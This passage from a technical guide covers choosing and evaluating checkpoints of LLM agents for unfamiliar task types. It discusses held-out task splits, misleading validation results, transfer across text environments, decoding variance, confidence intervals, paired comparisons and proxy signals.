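Leaving out a domain imitates the test on a new domain more closely, but it gave the worst results of the three methods. It did worse mostly because of Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Without that dataset, the three methods are within about two points of one another. Even knowing exactly which settings suit the new domain would not have helped much on most of these datasets, though it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7% on one set of wildlife photographs.

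Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that choosing a model on the test domain is not a valid way to measure generalisation, because it uses information the model should not have. They allowed each method only 20 looks at the test domain, and none for choosing a checkpoint within a run. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several new domains, since it is harder to fit a choice to all of them at once. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor readings, mainly chooses models on familiar domains, but it still adds results chosen on the test domain and warns about the weakness of each way of choosing.

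An agent developer could apply the left-out method to Ferraz and colleagues' easy task types. They would train three agents, one without placing tasks, one without examining tasks and one without cleaning tasks, and find the number of epochs after which each does best on the type it wasn't trained on. This would choose a length of training rather than a specific checkpoint, so the final run could still have one of its sudden drops at the chosen epoch.

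A developer who knows what the new tasks will be can legitimately use them to choose a checkpoint. For example, a developer who expects an agent to heat food can reserve some heating tasks for choosing the checkpoint and others for testing it. The success rate on the test tasks would measure how well the agent heats food, but not how well it handles an unfamiliar type of task. Measuring that would require test tasks of a type used in neither training nor checkpoint selection.

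### Validation leaders that fell behind

Even a development set with the right kind of novelty can mislead. Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, worked on ALFRED, the visual benchmark from which ALFWorld takes its tasks. They used success in unseen validation rooms to choose their model's design and its number of training epochs. They then submitted the winner for testing in a second set of unseen rooms, where the benchmark's organisers allow one submission a week. The table compares it with ABP, a rival model:

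| Model | Unseen rooms, validation | Unseen rooms, test | Familiar rooms, validation | Familiar rooms, test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kim and colleagues' model | 13.8% | 8.6% | 40.9% | 35.4% |
| ABP | 12.6% | 15.4% | 42.9% | 44.6% |

The researchers' model led by 1.2 points in the validation rooms but trailed by almost seven in the test rooms. They had seen success vary by about three points when they trained the same kind of model with different random seeds, so the lead could have been due to chance. They suspect that their choices had overfit to the appearance of the validation rooms. But their model also lost more than five points between validation and test in familiar rooms, while ABP gained almost two, so the new rooms' appearance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

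*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren et al., 2026) found similar reversals when AI systems made the choices. Six research agents, which plan and run machine learning experiments, each tried to turn the same nine-billion-parameter Qwen model into a better agent or problem solver. They could change its training data and procedure and, on two of the five tasks, its harness. They saw validation results as they worked, then each submitted one system for a hidden test.

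GPT-6-Astra's systems had the highest validation score on three tasks and tied for the highest on a fourth. Two of these systems were tested on tasks from the same benchmark as their validation tasks, and came first (software repair) and second (conversations with tools). The other two were tested on tasks from a different benchmark, and tied for third of six (terminal commands) and came fifth (another set of tool-use tasks). One run per research agent is too little to establish a rule, but the results suggest that validation scores are less reliable when the test tasks are less like the validation tasks.

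The terminal task shows how little a validation score can reveal. Before any changes, the starting system completed 8.9% of the test tasks. Five of the submitted systems had these results:

| Research agent | Validation tasks solved | Test success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi-K3 | 12 of 50 | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 50 | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 12 of 50 | 8.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 9 of 50 | 17.9% |
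| GLM-5.2 | 8 of 50 | 10.1% |

The three systems that tied in validation ranged from no improvement to the best result of the six. A score of 12 out of 50 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so noise alone could hide large differences between them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score probably also contains some same-item bias, because the model was chosen as the best of several mixtures of two trained models' weights.

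These comparisons involve separately developed systems, which can differ far more than neighbouring checkpoints do. A research agent's last attempt was also a riskier choice than the last checkpoint of a steady training run. On competition mathematics, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's later attempts solved none of the validation problems.

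## How to evaluate checkpoints of an agent meant for new tasks

A developer who wants an agent for new kinds of tasks must choose a checkpoint before seeing those tasks. The closest substitute for testing on them is to keep some other kinds of tasks out of training and run the saved checkpoints on those. No single experiment has tested this whole procedure, but each step guards against an error that researchers have run into.

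### Keep some task types out of training

The developer first divides the task types into three groups:

- Training types supply the expert trajectories.
- Development types serve to choose a checkpoint.
- Test types serve for one final measurement of the chosen checkpoint.

In ALFWorld, a developer could train an agent on placing, examining and cleaning tasks, choose a checkpoint using heating and cooling tasks, and test it on two-object tasks. The official training set contains 992 heating and cooling tasks and 813 two-object tasks, all of which are available for evaluation if the agent doesn't train on them. The official "unseen" set has only 44 heating and cooling tasks and 17 two-object tasks.

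Heating and cooling tasks belong in the same group because they need almost the same routine. If one were used for development and the other for testing, the test would be easier than a test on unfamiliar tasks should be. The checkpoint must also be chosen without using results on the test types, or the final score will no longer measure success at unfamiliar tasks.

Two or three task types are a small sample of the new tasks an agent might meet. Swapping the groups and training again would show whether the result depends on how the types were divided. If retraining is impractical, the developer can at least report results for each type separately, since an average could hide that an agent does well on heating tasks but never completes tasks that involve a second object.

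### When the new tasks are in another environment

Evaluating an agent meant for new environments requires development and test environments as well as new task types. Two studies of agents trained with reinforcement learning show that success in one environment can be a poor predictor of success in another.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models in five text environments: ALFWorld, the grid world BabyAI, WebShop (a simulated online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (crafting items in a Minecraft-like game). They sorted each environment's tasks by how often the untrained seven-billion-weight model succeeded, and trained some agents only on the easier ones. On the harder tasks, those agents' scores rose from 17.4 to 77.5 in WebShop and from 21.4 to 89.7 in ALFWorld. The researchers sorted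 tasks only by difficulty, so the harder ones were not necessarily of new types.

They then trained agents on all the tasks of one environment and tested them in all five. The larger model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each task, were:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No environment | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
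| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in ALFWorld raised the score there by 65 points, but raised scores in the other environments by only three points on average. Across all five agents, the average gain in unfamiliar environments was 3.4 points, and 3.3 for the smaller model. The BabyAI agent gained almost 22 points in BabyAI but lost nearly two thirds of its score in WebShop. Xi and colleagues think it had come to depend on the list of possible actions BabyAI provides at every step. Their later conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls transfer to new environments "unstable" instead of "weaker". That fits the table, where training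 in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses instead of small gains. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on trajectories from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, so that it could do some tasks in each. They then gave it 150 steps of reinforcement learning in one environment, with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, as a fourth option. They saved a checkpoint every 15 steps, averaged the success rates of the last four, and repeated each run with three random seeds:

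| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

All 12 success rates outside the training environment fell, by about four points on average. The studies may differ partly because this starting model had already been trained in three of the four environments, so it could lose skills it had learned there.

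The best checkpoint also depended on the environment in which the agent would be used. Extending the Sokoban run from 150 to 300 steps increased the gain in Sokoban from 36 to 68 points. Success rose from 34.0% to 36.9% in WebShop, but fell from 20.0% to 17.5% in ALFWorld and from 13.0% to 9.7% in ScienceWorld.

### Run the checkpoints as the agent will run

Testing every checkpoint is rarely necessary. Evenly spaced checkpoints show how task success changes over training. The last checkpoint should always be among them, since Chang and colleagues found that more elaborate selection rules barely improved on choosing it.

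Evaluation should use the same prompt, decoding method and step limit as deployment, because each affects how often the agent succeeds.

Decoding settings can matter more than the choice of checkpoint. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 real software issues, ten times in each configuration. DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of the issues at its recommended temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and 20.4% at temperature zero (effectively greedy decoding). For Devstral-2, the difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

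Greedy decoding did not make the results repeatable either, because small numerical differences in the computation can change a token. In two runs at temperature zero, the agent wrote the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file for some code in one run and a whole directory in the other. It fixed the issue only in the run where it searched the directory. Across all configurations, an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

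Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With greedy decoding, it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Repeated attempts at a question then give the same answer, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and only adding questions can reduce the error this causes in the average score.

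The developer should report the validation loss and success rate of every tested checkpoint, with separate success rates for training and development task types. Readers can then see whether the chosen checkpoint performs about as well as nearby checkpoints or much better than all of them.

### How many tasks are enough

If a checkpoint attempts each of n tasks once and succeeds on a share p, an approximate 95% interval for its true success rate is

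$$
p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

The 95% confidence interval around a 50% success rate extends about 12.5 points either way on the 61 hard ALFWorld tasks in the split that Ferraz and colleagues used. It extends about 8.5 points on all 134 tasks in ALFWorld's official "unseen" set and 1.8 points on the 3,000 development questions for the HotpotQA search agents.

The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. For one success in 61 attempts it gives 1.6% plus or minus 3.2 points, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.3% to 8.7%.

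Attempting each task several times helps, but less than adding tasks. If V is the variance of the true success rate from task to task, S the average variance between attempts at the same task, and K the number of attempts at each task, Miller gives the variance of the measured success rate as

$$
\frac{V+S/K}{n}
$$

More attempts shrink only S/K. Suppose the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes V equal to 1/12 and S equal to 1/6:

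| Tasks | Attempts at each | Rollouts | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 61 | 1 | 61 | ±12.5 points |
| 61 | 8 | 488 | ±8.1 points |
| 61 | unlimited | unlimited | ±7.2 points |
| 488 | 1 | 488 | ±4.4 points |

Treating eight attempts at each of 61 tasks as 488 independent tasks would shrink the reported interval from 8.1 points to 4.4. Eight attempts at heating the same mug show how reliably the agent heats that mug, but little about how it would do with other objects and kitchens. The ALFWorld sweep in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* avoids this mistake by averaging the eight attempts at each task and calculating the interval from the 96 task averages.

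A small pilot can show whether repeated attempts are worthwhile. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, V/(V + S), which is the share of variance due to differences between tasks. It is one third in the example above. If it is close to one, repeated attempts at a task nearly always have the same result, so the developer should use the rollouts for more tasks.

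Tasks within a group can also resemble one another. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Agent tasks of the same type raise the same problem. A thousand heating tasks can measure success at heating precisely, but they count as only one example of a new type.

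### Compare checkpoints on the same tasks

Two checkpoints that attempt the same tasks tend to succeed on the easy ones and fail on the difficult ones. A paired comparison removes this shared variation. Suppose an early and a late checkpoint each attempt 134 tasks once:

| | Late checkpoint succeeds | Late checkpoint fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early checkpoint succeeds | 55 | 6 |
| Early checkpoint fails | 18 | 55 |

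The early checkpoint completes 61 tasks and the late one 73, a difference of 9.0 percentage points. If the developer treated the scores as coming from unrelated tasks, the 95% interval for the difference would extend 11.9 points either way and include zero. Pairing the results by task narrows the interval to 7.0 points either way, which excludes zero.

McNemar's test uses only the 24 tasks on which the checkpoints' outcomes differ. If neither checkpoint were better, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2.3% of the time.

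For repeated attempts, a paired bootstrap is more suitable:

1. Average each checkpoint's attempts at each task.
2. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, keeping both checkpoints' averages for each task together.
3. Calculate the difference between the checkpoints on this new set.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

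Detecting small differences still takes many tasks. If neighbouring checkpoints disagree on 18% of tasks, as in the example, you need about 140 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. You need about 560 for a five-point difference and about 3,500 for a two-point difference.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs of each agent on their 500 issues would usually be enough to detect a two-point difference. Their calculation covers only the variation between runs on those issues. The runs can show which agent is better on those 500, but anyone generalizing to other issues must also account for how the result might change with a different set.

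Twelve checkpoints form 66 pairs, so a few pairs will probably look different by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects its results for the number of comparisons. Comparing each checkpoint only with the last one leaves 11 comparisons.

All these tests compare particular sets of weights, so the developer must repeat the training with different random seeds to find out whether six epochs are generally better than three. Suppose the epoch-6 checkpoint beats the epoch-3 checkpoint by 2, 5 and 8 points in three runs. The average gain is 5 points, but with only three runs the 95% interval is about −2.5 to 12.5. If the gains differ between runs because of training, adding test tasks would not narrow the interval much.

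### Spend a fixed number of rollouts in two stages

A developer can save rollouts by screening many checkpoints roughly and then testing the best few more carefully. Suppose there are 12 checkpoints and a budget of 2,400 rollouts, with one attempt at each task:

1. Run all 12 checkpoints on the same 100 development tasks, using 1,200 rollouts.
2. Keep the last checkpoint and the three best of the others.
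3. Run these four on 300 fresh development tasks, using the other 1,200 rollouts.
4. Choose the checkpoint with the highest score on the fresh tasks.
5. Run it once on the test types, and report that result whatever it is.

The second stage must use new tasks because the checkpoints that did best in screening were probably lucky on the first 100. In ALFWorld, the 992 heating and cooling tasks are enough for both stages. The final test also needs separate rollouts. If the agent attempted all 813 two-object tasks, the 95% confidence interval would extend at most 3.4 percentage points either way.

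If two checkpoints disagree on 18% of tasks, the interval for the difference between them is ±8.3 points in the first stage and ±4.8 in the second. Spreading the same budget evenly would give each checkpoint 200 tasks and an interval of ±5.9 points. The two-stage plan is only a little more precise for the leading candidates, but it also compares them on tasks that weren't used to select them.

Screening will usually keep a checkpoint that is much better than the rest. A checkpoint with a true lead of eight points over all ten rivals for the three places has about a 3% chance of scoring below any given rival. It loses its place only if at least three rivals score higher, which happens less than one time in ten. With a true lead of two points, each rival has a 32% chance of scoring higher, so screening will often discard it. The developer loses little in that case, because its replacement is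 almost as good.

If the second stage does not show a clear difference between the leading checkpoint and the last one, either is a reasonable choice, but the result does not support a claim that checkpoint selection improved the agent.

The plan resembles successive halving, which drops the weaker half of the candidates in each round and tests the rest further. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) used this method to choose among adapters (sets of LoRA weights) and matched the results of testing every adapter equally, while using substantially fewer evaluations. Those adapters were trained on different tasks, so neighbouring checkpoints of an agent may be harder to tell apart.

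The version in *Think More or Read More?* (2026) draws new questions in each round but ranks the candidates by their average over all rounds. That average uses more data but keeps any luck from the early rounds.

### What to record besides success

Two checkpoints with the same success rate can fail in different ways, and on difficult tasks both may have a success rate near zero. The rollouts contain enough information to tell them apart:

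| Measure | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong format | the agent has not learned the interface, or has forgotten it |
| Well-formed commands that the environment rejects | the agent does not know what is possible in its situation |
| The same action repeated with the same result | the agent ignores feedback and gets stuck in a loop |
| Replies without reasoning | training has removed a step the agent may need on unfamiliar tasks |
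| Share of mistakes after which the agent still finishes | the agent cannot recover |
| Subgoals completed | the agent fails at one particular stage |
| Episodes that reach the step or context limit | the agent is too slow or writes too much |
| Share of tasks completed on every attempt | the agent's successes depend on luck |
| Scores on unrelated tests | the agent has lost general abilities |

Evaluations should count format errors and rejected commands separately. In the final ALFWorld tests of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, only 0.5% of the agents' replies had the wrong format, but another 11.8% contained a well-formed command that was not possible then. Each of these used up one of the agent's 50 steps. In 1.9% of episodes, the agent failed because it filled its context window before reaching the step limit.

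Xi and colleagues used a language model to sort their agents' failures into eight kinds. Agents trained in WebShop lost track of earlier information in 4.3% of their failures there, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. One agent trained in ALFWorld got stuck when it had to search for answers, repeatedly sending almost the same query and getting the same results.

An agent that doesn't reason before acting can still do well in a familiar environment. Liu and colleagues trained some agents to act without writing out their thoughts. In one comparison, an agent trained this way in ALFWorld completed 77.0% of tasks there, while one that reasoned first completed 73.0%. In WebShop, which was new to them, the first completed 0.8% and the second 15.2%. The web agents that stopped reasoning during fine-tuning also failed on new tasks, so if a checkpoint includes reasoning in a smaller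 share of its replies, that is a reason to test it more widely.

Counting how often each checkpoint recovers from its mistakes can be misleading because checkpoints make different mistakes. For a fairer comparison, the developer can save situations that follow typical mistakes, such as an agent standing at the wrong appliance with a cold mug, and start every checkpoint from each one.

When successes are rare, the developer can compare checkpoints by the subgoals they complete. For a heating task, these could be finding the mug, picking it up, heating it and putting it in the cabinet. The developer needs the result for each subgoal as well as the total, because an agent that no longer heats the mug but always puts it in the cabinet has lost the new skill, even though it completes three of the four subgoals.

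Repeated attempts also measure consistency. On the software issues, one configuration of DeepSWE-preview succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts. Given five attempts at each issue, it fixed 52.9% of the issues at least once but only 15.5% every time. The higher figure matters if tests can filter out failed attempts, and the lower one if users need the agent to work every time.

To check general abilities, the developer can run the original model and each candidate checkpoint on a few short tests outside the agent's work. These can include a test of instruction-following, which long fine-tuning can badly damage. The tests take far less compute than rollouts because they need no environment.

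### Cheaper signals for costly or unsafe rollouts

Some agents are too slow to run hundreds of times, and others could do harm, for example by making real payments. Sometimes the developer also has no automatic way to tell whether a task succeeded. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* had no such check for its command-line training tasks, so its researchers trained for a fixed seven epochs and kept the last checkpoint. A developer who wants more guidance has several signals to choose from:

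| Signal | Advantage over validation loss | Remaining weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top-ranked action matches the expert's | does not depend on confidence | counts good alternatives as errors and stays on the expert's path | a similar error count predicted success in simulated driving |
| Margin between good and bad actions | can give credit for good alternatives | someone must label the actions | a similar gap widened along with accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
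| Loss on expert corrections in situations the agent reached | covers the agent's own mistakes | still depends on confidence | similar recordings improved predictions in simulated driving |

The driving results come from Codevilla and colleagues, and the multiple-choice results come from Ni and colleagues. None of this evidence involves choosing checkpoints of a text agent. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* collected the right kind of corrections, but used them for training and did not test whether loss on them could identify the best checkpoint.

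If G is the set of good actions in a situation h and B the set of bad ones, the margin can be defined as

$$
m=\log\sum_{a\in G}\pi(a\mid h)-\log\sum_{b\in B}\pi(b\mid h)
$$

Suppose an agent looking for a candle can go to a drawer, as the expert did, go to a countertop, which is just as good, or repeat a command that has already failed. An early checkpoint gives these actions probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and a later one gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The later checkpoint is less likely to repeat the failed command, but the loss on the expert's action rises from 0.80 to 3.00. The margin, which is the log-odds of choosing either good action over the failed command, also rises, from 1.39 to 2.94.

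Corrections need to come from situations that several checkpoints reached. Later checkpoints may never make an early checkpoint's mistakes, so corrections of those mistakes would be weak evidence of how the later agents perform. Counting how often each checkpoint's top-ranked action agrees with the corrections would also remove the effect of confidence, though this combination is untested on text agents.

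Before relying on any of these signals, a developer can run four or five widely spaced checkpoints in a simulator or under close supervision. If a signal ranks even these incorrectly, it is unlikely to separate checkpoints that are closer together.

### What validation loss is still good for

Validation loss takes little compute to measure throughout training, and it can reveal faults that would waste rollouts. An implausibly low loss at the start may mean that some validation trajectories are also in the training data. A much higher loss on trajectories from one source may point to a wrong conversation format or damaged files. A rise at the start of a new epoch is less alarming, since the HotpotQA agents' loss also rose at that point while the agents were improving.

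A sudden spike in the middle of an epoch, or a loss that stops being a valid number, usually means training has become unstable. The learning rate may be too high, or one batch may contain faulty examples. The developer can stop the run without testing the agent.

Validation loss is also useful for coarse comparisons between runs on the same data. O'Neill and colleagues' results support using it to rule out bad learning rates, and Kang and colleagues' results support using it to choose a model for further reinforcement learning. The developer can then reserve rollouts for the few remaining runs.

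If expert trajectories exist for the development task types, recording the loss on them takes almost no extra compute. If this loss agrees with the rollout results across several training runs, that would be a reason to use fewer rollouts in the next one.
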